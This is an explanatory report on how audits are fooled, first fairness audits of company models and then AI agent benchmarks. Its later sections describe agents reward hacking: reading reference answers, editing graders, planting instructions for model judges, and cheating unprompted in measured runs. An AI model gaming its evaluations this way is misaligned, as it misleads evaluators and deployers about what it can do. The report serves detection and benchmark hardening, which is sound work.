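Lafargue and colleagues trained a neural network on each of seven datasets. Adult is a US census dataset about who earns more than $50,000. Five others also describe the US population, and the last contains artificially generated bank-account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. The full audit data had 5,000 records for Adult and 20,000 for each of the others. For each cheating method, they drew 100 samples, kept the best one that passed all seven tests, and lowered the target if none did. The table gives the highest ratio that any method in the main comparison reached without detection.

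| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no gain |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

An unfair model could pass the 0.8 bar on three of the seven datasets. Two of them, income and travel time, had true ratios of nearly 0.7, so the auditee had to raise the measured ratio by only a little over 0.1. On the other four, the ratio stayed well below the bar.

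The bank fraud model is the worrying case, because a sample of 2,000 records let it appear perfectly fair when its true ratio was only 0.35. Positive outcomes occur in about 1% of cases, so a sample that size contains only about 20 of them, and adding or removing a few changes the ratio greatly. An auditor should therefore judge whether a sample is large enough by counting the rarer outcome in each group, because the total number of records can be misleading.

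The KL tests were the most effective against invented records. On the employment, public coverage and fraud data, they rejected every sample made by changing people's features or by editing the group and decision. None of the seven tests reliably detected samples made by reweighting or matching, which use real records. Leaving out the MMD tests made almost no difference, except that the highest undetected ratio on the fraud data rose from 0.80 to 0.85 for 20% samples. The Wasserstein test on complete records was the slowest, taking 32 seconds for a sample of 4,000, compared with about three for KL.

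These figures assume that the auditee knows which tests the authority will run and can try them out in private. In half of the cases where a fairer-looking sample passed the tests, the auditee needed no more than four attempts.

Running seven tests also makes it more likely that an honest company is flagged. If each test wrongly flags 5% of honest samples and one flag is enough to fail, about 30% of honest companies would fail if the tests were independent. The actual rate is lower because the tests overlap, but an authority should still ask for another sample before it accuses anyone.

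Stealthily biased sampling did badly under these conditions. When Lafargue and colleagues tried it on Adult, only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests. The best had a ratio of 0.47, and none of the 20% samples passed. The comparison is a little unfair, since the method aims for exactly equal approval rates and Fukuchi and colleagues designed it to fool someone who can't see the decisions. But the result shows how much access to the decisions helps the detector.

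When Lafargue and colleagues reran the original code on the Adult dataset with newer software, it was unclear whether the stealthy sample had any advantage over the crude one. In the original results, the stealthy sample was slightly closer to the reference data, with an overall distance of 23.6 compared with 23.9 for the crude sample. In the rerun, the crude sample was closer, at 23.2 compared with 24.1, although results on simulated data barely changed.

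Lafargue and colleagues also tested models that predict from a photograph whether people would call a face attractive. They compared people with and without heavy make-up, and the true ratios were about 0.35. Manipulation usually raised the ratio to 0.95 or more without detection in samples of 10%, but never to 0.7 in samples of 20%. Tests that compared images by features extracted by a neural network were more sensitive than tests on raw pixels, and they recommend using both.

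### Who should draw the sample, and how large it should be

The simplest remedy is for the auditor to draw the sample. The company can give the auditor a numbered list of every decision in the period, then supply the records for numbers the auditor picks at random. Before the draw, the company should record a digital fingerprint of the full file so that it can't secretly edit the records once it knows which ones the auditor wants. The auditor should also accept only one draw, since a company that can keep asking for new ones will eventually get a favorable sample.

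If the company chooses the sample, the sample has to be large enough for a check to detect that it is skewed. When the true approval rates are 30% and 50%, any sample with an approval ratio of 0.8 fails a combined 95% test once it has about 220 people per group. When the true rates are 37.5% and 50%, a ratio of 0.75, the sample needs about 3,800 people per group before it fails. A model just below the bar is therefore much easier to disguise than one far below it, though it also does less harm.

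Lafargue and colleagues also want auditors to be able to request additional samples. This helps because a cheating company has to shift every sample in the same direction. Five samples of 100 people per group might each pass, but pooled, they give 500 per group, and the shift is back to 2.5 to 2.7 standard errors.

All of these checks need the company's real decisions as a reference. Public statistics may show how old or how rich the applicants are, but not how many of them the model approved. An authority that has the full dataset can calculate the true ratio and see from it that the model is unfair. The statistical test helps it judge whether the sample was misleading by chance or by design.

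Full access doesn't help if the dataset is incomplete. A company that deletes the records of refused applicants from group A before the audit will pass every comparison between the sample and the remaining records. The authority can look for missing people by comparing the number of records with the company's accounts, or by asking some applicants directly and checking that they appear in the dataset.

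### The privacy objection

Companies often have reasons to refuse full access to their data. Loan and hiring files contain people's incomes, and sometimes their race or disabilities, and each extra copy could be stolen. Fukuchi and colleagues assume that a company will publish as little as possible because its data are confidential. In Lafargue and colleagues' scenario, the auditor can't see most of the data for "regulatory or sovereignty reasons."

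This is a good argument against giving a private auditor every record, but a weak one for letting the company choose the sample. If the auditor picks 1,000 record numbers at random, the company discloses no more records than if it had picked 1,000 itself. The list of numbers doesn't need to contain names or other personal details.

The authority can also check the two approval rates with only four totals, one for each combination of group and decision. In a large dataset, these totals reveal almost nothing about any individual. The company could lie about them, so the authority still needs the power to inspect the underlying records. It can do that on the company's premises and take away only the results. Very small groups are harder to protect, because a total of one or two people can identify somebody.

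Drawing the sample at random stops the company from choosing which records the auditor sees, but the company still controls the model. It could alter the model's answers during the audit or replace the model afterwards. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies how biased a classifier can be while agreeing with every answer in the audit set, and compares random audit sets with sets that the auditor builds to limit this bias.

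## Companies that change their answers when they know they are being audited

Even a random sample can mislead an auditor if the company can work out which items the auditor will check and treat them differently. Meta did something close to this in Japan in 2024, when regulators were upset about advertisements for fake investments and fake celebrity endorsements on Facebook and Instagram. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed this from internal Meta documents on 31 December 2025, in an article reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

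### Scam advertisements in Japan

Meta's Ad Library is a public database where anyone can search the company's advertisements by keyword. Meta's staff realised that Japanese regulators were using such searches as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads in the library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The stated aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". A memo recorded fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in the last four days.

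*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes these searches as the regulators' own. According to Reuters, Meta took them from Japanese users of the library in general, so it was guessing what the regulators would type.

Meta had feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking advertisers. Japan did not impose the rule, and a prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. It is unknown whether the clean-up changed the government's mind, since the ministry declined to comment. Meta thought the tactic had worked well enough to add it to a "general global playbook", and compiled lists of likely search terms for other countries.

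Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam ads from the library is not misleading, because Meta removes them from its platforms too. He also said that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. His first point is fair, and it makes the Japanese case milder than sending a regulator false data. But fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms only if the searches are a fair sample of all the ads. Suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' searches would find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the regulators find no scam ads, while users still see the other 9,500.

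On 3 December 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta's handling of scam ads breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), the Commission found millions of deceptive ads, and Meta "firmly" rejected the findings.

### How few answers a company has to change

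A company that runs a model on its own servers can leave the model as it is and change the answers it sends to the auditor. The company usually knows when to do this because regulators normally have to announce an audit in advance, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*.

Both groups of researchers measure fairness with the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions:

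d = p₁ − p₀

If a lender approves 50% of one group and 30% of the other, the gap is 0.20. The lender passes if the gap, ignoring its sign, is no larger than a tolerance the auditor sets.

Changing one answer in a group of n people moves that group's rate by 1/n and doesn't affect the other group's. A change therefore does most in the smaller group, whose size is n_min. To pass, the company has to change at least

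m = (|d| − tolerance) × n_min

answers, rounded up. If an auditor sends 400 queries, 200 for each group, and the gap is 0.01 above the tolerance, the company needs to change only two answers.

The company needs to change even fewer answers when the groups are uneven. With an excess of 0.10, it has to change 20 of the 400 answers if the groups are equal, but only four if the smaller group has 40 people. Changing the minimum number works as long as the smaller group contains enough answers of the kind the company wants to change.

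Unlike the biased samples in the loan example, these answers are false, so a single one could prove fraud if the auditor recognised it. That is difficult for an auditor who sees only the altered answers, because they match what a fair model would produce. The company may not need to make an answer up. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* studies a version in which the developer returns the model's real answer to a different input.

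### Questions whose answers the auditor already knows

A canary is an audit query whose true answer the auditor already knows. If the company changes it, the auditor has caught the company. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of this as

P = 1 − (1 − q · m/n)^k

where the company has changed m of the n answers, the auditor has planted k canaries, and q is the chance that the company can't tell a canary from an ordinary query. Each canary catches the company with probability q · m/n, and the formula gives the chance that at least one does.

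With q = 0.8, five canaries catch the two changed answers among 400 about 2% of the time, and fifty canaries would catch them 18% of the time. If the company has changed 20 answers, five canaries catch it 18% of the time and fifty catch it 87% of the time. Canaries are therefore much better at catching many changed answers than a few, and a company that is only just over the tolerance needs to change only a few.

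The value of q is an assumption. A company that keeps a log of queries to its public service might notice that an audit query matches a recent one, and answer it honestly.

The source of the canaries' reference answers is also a problem. Godinot and colleagues suggest paying members of the public to label them, or putting the same queries to the company's public service beforehand. People can supply the correct answer, but an honest model sometimes gets it wrong. One of the models in the paper's own experiments is only 67% accurate, so it would disagree with about a third of canaries labelled that way without any tampering. The formula counts any disagreement as proof of tampering, which makes sense only if the auditor knows what the model itself would output. The auditor therefore has to take the labels from the public service, and these are reliable only if the company hasn't updated the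 model in the meantime.

### An audit that hides its questions

Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the company answers without knowing which questions count. It works like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large candidate set of inputs. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions.
2. The company runs its model on every candidate and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them.
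3. The auditor secretly draws a random audit set from the candidates and includes some canaries.
4. The auditor fetches those answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries it is reading.
5. The auditor checks that the answers came from the committed table, checks the canaries and calculates the gap.

Step 4 uses encryption that lets the company calculate with numbers it cannot read. Suppose the table holds the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the company, which multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can decrypt. The company does the same calculation on the whole table whichever entry the auditor wants, so it learns nothing from doing it. The auditor learns only the answers it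 asked for, which matters to a company that regards its model as a trade secret.

Retrieval takes little time or data. Fetching one entry took 1.1 milliseconds and about 8 KiB of data from a 128 KiB table, and 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB from an 8 GiB table. If each yes-or-no answer takes one bit, the smaller table can hold about a million answers. The largest audit in the paper's experiments needs 18,225, which would take about 20 seconds and 150 MB to fetch from the smaller table. These figures exclude preparing the table, and the company also has to run its model on more inputs than the auditor will use. But the model needs no changes, and running a neural network directly on encrypted inputs would be far slower.

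### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three public datasets: one on credit-card customers who may default, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and HateDay, a collection of posts from one day on Twitter used to study hate speech. In each case they set the tolerance at half the model's real gap, so the company had to hide the other half. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit set, and the company wanted an 80% chance of passing the hidden audit. The last two columns show the chance that 50 canaries would catch the company.

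| Data and groups compared | Real gap | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, hidden audit | Caught, ordinary | Caught, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
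| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The company has to change about four times as many answers in the hidden audit, and in most rows its chance of being caught nearly doubles. But with 50 canaries, it would still escape detection more than half the time in five of the seven cases.

HateDay is the worst case. The gap is only 0.008 and the smaller language group makes up just 8% of the posts, so changing 26 of the 36,450 answers is enough to hide it. By the canary formula, an auditor would need about 5,000 canaries for a 95% chance of catching the changes. A gap this small can still matter when the outcome is rare. If a filter removed 1.2% of posts in one language and 0.4% in another, the gap would also be 0.008, but speakers of the first language would lose posts three times as often.

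Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling the groups more evenly, and spreading the canaries evenly would also help. With 50 canaries scattered at random over the HateDay posts, only about four land in the smaller group, where the company makes its changes. If the auditor put 25 in each group, the chance of catching the company would rise from 2.8% to about 15%. Moving the changes to the larger group wouldn't help the company, because it would have to alter about the same share of answers there.

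### Where the improvement comes from

Security improves by less than the fourfold increase in changed answers suggests, because half of that increase comes only from the candidate set being twice as large as the audit set. A canary's chance of catching the company depends on the share of answers changed, not the number. If the candidate set were a hundred times larger, the company would have to change a hundred times as many answers to change the same share, but the same number of canaries would be no more likely to catch it.

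The rest of the increase comes from uncertainty. In an ordinary audit the company can bring the gap down exactly to the tolerance. If it did that across a hidden audit's candidate set, it would fail about half the time, because a random sample can easily look a little less fair than the whole. So it has to aim lower, and the theorem in the paper gives it a safety margin of

√(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

where n_min is again the size of the smaller group in the audit set and δ is the risk of failing that the company will accept. With this margin, the number of answers to change is (|d| − tolerance + margin) × N_min, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set.

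For COMPAS and race, n_min is 473 and δ is 0.2, which gives a margin of 0.11. The tolerance is only 0.082, so the company would have to aim for a gap below zero. That is impossible, so Godinot and colleagues assume that it removes the gap completely. The margin is larger than the tolerance in all seven rows of the table. In every row, then, they compare a company that hides half its gap in the ordinary audit with one that hides all of it in the hidden audit, and this difference alone accounts for the doubling.

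The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for an 80% chance of passing, but a real company may need fewer, because the margin comes from a worst-case inequality that is very cautious here. A tighter version in the paper's appendix would cut the COMPAS figure from 156 changes to about 143. The ordinary standard error of the gap in this audit is at most about 0.02, so a margin of 0.017 should already give the company its 80% chance. It would then need only about 94 changes, and an auditor using 50 canaries would catch it about 75% of the time, compared with 68% in the ordinary audit and 90% in the table. A company willing to accept a 50% chance of passing could make 78 changes and would be no more likely to be caught than in an ordinary audit.

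The margin also shrinks as the audit grows. With 200 people per group and a 5% accepted risk, it is 0.21, which is more than most tolerances. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 3,500 people per group. Hiding the questions therefore adds most to small audits, which are also the ones that an honest company just inside the tolerance could fail by bad luck.

The hidden audit is still useful because the company can no longer be certain of passing, and the digest stops it from changing its answers later. But since the company knows the candidate set, it can fill in the whole table with a fairer model than the one its customers get, and only the canaries can catch this. Godinot and colleagues say that a stronger protocol would run the company's model on encrypted questions, with no shared candidate set, but they consider this too slow and restrictive for now. Another option is zero-knowledge proofs,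 which can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model.

### An auditor with private data

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor a dataset of known answers instead of a few canaries. The auditor collects labelled examples privately, sends them to the company and counts how often the company's answers are wrong. A company that has changed many answers to look fair will probably have made some of them wrong. If the error rate exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the company has been dishonest.

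The auditor has to keep the audit data private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows the examples, their labels and the threshold can always find a set of answers that is both fair enough and accurate enough to pass, as long as such a set exists. If none exists, the audit is pointless, because no company could pass it honestly. A well-known public dataset therefore gives an auditor very little protection against this manipulation.

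Researchers used celebrity photographs and US census records from Minnesota to test how much a company could hide from an auditor with private data. They faked the answers by applying four standard fairness methods only to what the auditor would see. The company could hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which in almost every case was the model's entire gap. The auditor could then detect the faking only if the fake answers contained too many errors.

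More queries didn't always help the auditor. When Garcia Bourrée and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 5,000, the gap that the company could hide without crossing the threshold fell to zero for a model that predicted whether a celebrity was smiling. In the other three cases they plotted, the company could always hide some of the gap.

For example, suppose the auditor sends 1,000 queries, 500 per group, and allows 150 errors. The company's real answers contain 120. It can change 30 correct refusals in the disadvantaged group to approvals, which narrows the gap in approval rates by 30/500, or six percentage points, and still stay within the limit. With 10,000 queries, both the spare errors and the groups are ten times larger, so the company can still hide six points. A tighter error limit would help, but the auditor can set one only for an easy task, such as spotting smiles, on which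 all decent models are about equally accurate.

The auditor's labels can also help the company. If the labels have equal rates of positive outcomes in the two groups, making the answers fairer tends to bring them closer to the labels. In the theoretical model, the auditor then cannot detect the change.

The threshold can also flag honest companies. In their experiments on the number of queries, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set it at the error rate of the best model they had trained for the task. A company with an honest but mediocre model would exceed that rate, and the auditor would conclude that it was lying. In their theory, they rule this out by assuming that an honest company always stays below the threshold, but a real auditor can't assume that. A high error rate is a reason to investigate, but it is much weaker evidence of fraud than a canary whose answer has changed.

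### Asking through the public service

An auditor can also pose as a customer. In Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues' *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), the auditor sends most of its queries through the official audit interface and checks some of the answers against the public service. If both sources give exactly the same kind of information, a single mismatch shows that something is wrong.

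The audit interface and the public website usually don't take exactly the same inputs. For a hiring system, the audit interface might have a field for gender, while the website takes only a CV. The auditor has to guess the applicant's gender, for example from the last letter of their first name, which was right for 94.2% of the French names in the experiment. Wrong guesses will produce some mismatches even if the company is honest. In 127 checks, the auditor should expect about seven mismatches and can treat more than 12 as suspicious.

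In a test on the Adult income data, the model gave women positive answers at only 0.24 times the rate for men. The simulated company changed 32% of women's negative answers to positive ones in the audit interface, and an auditor who used only that interface passed the company. With 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries, the auditor caught the company 70% of the time. The paper's formula gives almost 100% for the same settings, so 70% may be too low.

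The auditor has to work out the accuracy of its guesses from independent sources, such as a census. If the company supplies that figure, it can understate their accuracy, and the mismatches it has caused will look like ordinary errors.

This seems the most promising of the three approaches because it compares what the company tells the auditor with what it tells everyone else. The auditor still needs the audit interface because public queries are often slow and may leave out the details needed to compare groups. It therefore makes sense to use a small number of public queries to check the company's honesty and the audit interface for the rest.

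The approach depends on the company not recognising the auditor. The researchers suggest changing internet addresses and imitating ordinary users, which may work for a social network. It is much harder with a bank, because a loan application needs a real person with a real credit history, and submitting hundreds of invented applications could be illegal.

A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, such as a model update or a bug in a data feed. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found large differences between TikTok's official data interface and what users could see. Those differences alone don't show that anyone intended to deceive, but they do show that the official data are too unreliable to base an audit on.

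Outside researchers also need access to the public data to make these comparisons. In 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were not giving them adequate access. According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the Commission thought that burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

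## Agent benchmarks whose scoring can be won without doing the task

In the cases so far, a person or a company manipulated the test. An AI agent can sometimes do this without help. An agent is a model that carries out a job in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The test gives it a working computer, where those tools may let it reach the answers or the software that computes its score.

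### How an agent benchmark works

An agent benchmark consists of tasks, an environment in which the agent can act, and a scoring harness, the software that runs the benchmark and decides whether the agent solved each task. In SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, each task is a bug report from a real open-source project. The environment is a container, a closed-off workspace with the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The harness applies the agent's changes and runs two sets of tests. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the second checks that the rest of the program still works. The agent can't see either set, and its changes have to pass both.

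A pass is good evidence of skill only if the agent can't pass without doing the task. The arithmetic is the same as for altered test images. An agent that honestly solves 40% of the tasks and passes 15% of the rest by a shortcut scores 49%. If shortcuts work on every task, even an agent that solves none of them can score 100%.

Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, sort the shortcuts into two kinds. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the answer somewhere, such as on the internet. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing what the evaluator wanted. Many researchers call both reward hacking. NIST's *Background* argues that an unintended solution spoils the score whether or not the agent understood that it was breaking a rule, and that it puts models that stick to the intended task at a disadvantage.

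### The BenchJack audit

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigates how many tasks an agent could win by shortcuts. It presents BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through a three-stage audit. The agent first maps the benchmark's code and notes every place where a tested model's output enters the scoring. It then searches for known types of flaw. Finally, it writes a program that tries to maximize the score without solving any tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to a model during a real test.

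Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks that cover programming, web browsing, desktop software, machine-learning engineering and computer networks. It scored close to 100% on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, which bundles together very different kinds of task, and even there it won every task in one part. The audit found 219 flaws, which fall into eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change things that the grader depends on.
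- The reference answers are somewhere the agent can read them, such as a local folder or a public web page.
- The grader runs text from the agent as if it were program code.
- A language model does the judging, and the agent's answer can contain instructions to the judge.
- The grader looks for certain words or numbers and accepts answers that merely contain them.
- The scoring logic has a gap, such as a crash that doesn't count as a failure.
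- The grader accepts a result, such as a test log, that the agent could have written.
- The agent has powers that the task doesn't require, such as full administrator rights.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of how bad a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task. A hundred small bugs may barely change the score, while one shared folder can compromise every task. Shared environments accounted for relatively few of the 219 flaws, but they were one of the two most common reasons that an entire benchmark could be exploited, along with accepting results that the agent could have written.

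### Which repairs held

Wang and colleagues then added a second coding agent to repair the benchmarks. In each round, BenchJack attacks a benchmark and the second agent patches the flaws that the attack exploited. This repeats on the patched version until BenchJack finds no new exploits, or until the remaining flaws can't be fixed without redesigning the benchmark.

The first repair nearly always stopped the original attack. BenchJack then searched for another, and its success varied widely across benchmarks. For seven of them, the table shows the share of tasks it could still win.

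| Benchmark | Still winnable after repair | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 6% | loose matching of short answers |
| OSWorld | 8% | no reason required for declaring a task impossible |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% | test log comes from where the agent's code ran |
| NetArena | 69% | agent's code runs inside the grader's own process |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80% | test log comes from where the agent's code ran |
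| SkillsBench | 90% | agent can replace software that the grader uses |
| Terminal-Bench | 95% | agent has administrator rights where the tests run |

Wang and colleagues continued the loop on four of the better-designed benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of tasks that could be won by cheating fell from near 100% to under 10%, and it reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld within three rounds. BenchJack could no longer find a way to cheat on those two, but a stronger attacker still might.

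Patches did not work where the agent and the grader shared a process, a container or a user account, as in FrontierSWE, NetArena, Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench. An agent that controls the machine producing the evidence can also get around any check that runs on it. The remedy is to run the tests in a container that the agent has never touched. SWE-bench Pro does this in part, which is probably why it did so much better than SWE-bench Verified. Wang told Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, that many agent benchmarks skip the system design stage of traditional software development.

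A patch can also reject honest work. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, guard against this with a third agent, which tries to solve the task properly after each patch. If it fails, the loop discards the patch. On KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics chips, they replaced this agent with a single known solution to save money. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, which went undetected because the known solution didn't use that method.

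Their loop cut a stronger model's success rate at cheating on KernelBench from 76% to zero. On Terminal-Bench, where tasks share less scoring code, the rate fell only from 39% to 17%.

### Do agents cheat when nobody asks them to?

BenchJack's results show that someone could cheat on these benchmarks, but not that any published score is false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show models using these exploits in normal runs. BenchJack also reads the benchmark's source code, which a model under test may never see.

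Zhong and colleagues' audit came closer to real conditions by telling three leading models to cheat but giving them only the task description. The models cheated successfully on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%), and on 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack had won nearly all of Terminal-Bench, so access to the code helps a lot. On one KernelBench task, models without the code failed in all 49 attempts to find a trick that models with the code found twice.

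Most agents under test are not told to cheat, but some do anyway. When Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test logs, they found that cheating had succeeded in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and in about the same share on SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where the agent is supposed to exploit a particular security hole but some agents simply crashed the target server.

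*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found far more cheating than CAISI did. Under ordinary instructions, 41.5% of runs passed, but only 26.1% passed without cheating. Cheated passes therefore made up about 15% of runs, compared with CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench. The models and test conditions differed, so the two figures don't show a trend. The 15-point gap also somewhat overstates how much cheating inflated the scores, since a model that looked up an answer might have solved the task anyway. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so the results for individual models are unreliable.

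Closing the loopholes doesn't stop agents from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models programming tasks in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly all the models tried to find it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes the habit to training environments that did leak answers. Newer models may be improving. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

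Evidence that published scores were inflated is rarer. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but according to Wang and colleagues, it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's version history. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21.48 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro with measures against such shortcuts in place.

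The clearest cases are three agents that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench identified on their leaderboard. The maintainers removed two of them and treat both as cheating by the submitter. OpenBlock's OB-1 contained encrypted solutions, and the company apologised publicly. QuantFlow's Pilot came with the test files for each task, which QuantFlow called an accident, and the maintainers invited the company to resubmit. The third, ForgeCode's agent, had downloaded solutions from the internet in several runs, which the maintainers rescored to zero. A deployer who relied on the leaderboard would have been misled about all three.

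Some suspicions of cheating turn out to be unfounded. In November 2025 a maintainer of SWE-bench (2025) compared the submitted fixes with the reference solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% matched exactly, and no normal submission exceeded 13%. One submission had a match rate of 78.7%, apparently because of an upload mistake. Its files included 1,736 answers to tasks outside the benchmark, many of which appeared to be copies of the reference solutions. On the 500 tasks that counted, its match rate was only 3.2%. The check would miss an agent that copied a fix and then changed a line.

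### Grading errors without any cheating

A benchmark can also give the wrong result when everyone is honest. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets out two conditions for a sound agent test. Task validity means an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means the grader records a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. If both conditions hold, a pass means the agent has the skill.

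The paper turns these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers what to report when a benchmark can't fully meet them. According to a companion article, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the checklist has 43 items. Of the ten benchmarks its creators assessed, seven had shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven failed on outcome validity.

On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The grader compares the airline's database with the expected final state and checks the replies for certain text. If the right outcome is to leave the bookings alone, an idle agent can pass without applying the airline's rules, which is a failure of task validity. WebArena has shown poor outcome validity. On a task that asked how long a route would take, its grader accepted the answer "45 + 8 minutes", although the right answer was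 63 minutes.

Errors can lower scores too. The desktop benchmark OSWorld relied partly on websites that had since changed, and underestimated agents by 28 percentage points.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for quality, mostly found tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that wrong solutions could pass, but that was not its main finding.

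The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen for being difficult, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could honestly solve those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen related material in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks had tests weak enough to let incomplete fixes pass.

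Even when an agent passes without exploiting the scoring, the result may mean less than a deployer assumes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Unlike human programmers, however, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

How much these errors matter depends on what the score is for. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the order of the 19 agents. Someone choosing the best agent could have used the faulty version without much harm, but a 12-point error could easily decide whether an agent meets a fixed quality bar.

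### NIST's advice to evaluators

In late 2025 CAISI published its lessons in NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Its first recommendation is to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. Spot checks can miss rare cheating, so CAISI uses several language models to review every transcript. It started with models that flagged too much, had people check the flags, and refined the models' instructions. The models became more reliable when CAISI also gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

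Such reviewers also need checking. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) applied an AI judge to 3,810 successful runs but validated it on only 39 of them, labelled by hand. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* now offers 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench runs for testing these judges, but only 154 are clean, so it understates how much false alarms matter in practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 successful runs involved cheating, and a judge catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the honest runs. About 50 of the roughly 60 runs it flags will be honest.

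CAISI also recommends closing the loopholes. It now runs coding tests entirely offline, while its cybersecurity tests let agents install software and visit approved websites. Evaluators can delete traces of the solution from the environment, add hidden checks and stop agents from editing the scoring files. The drawback of cutting off internet access is that some tasks need it and a real user would have it.

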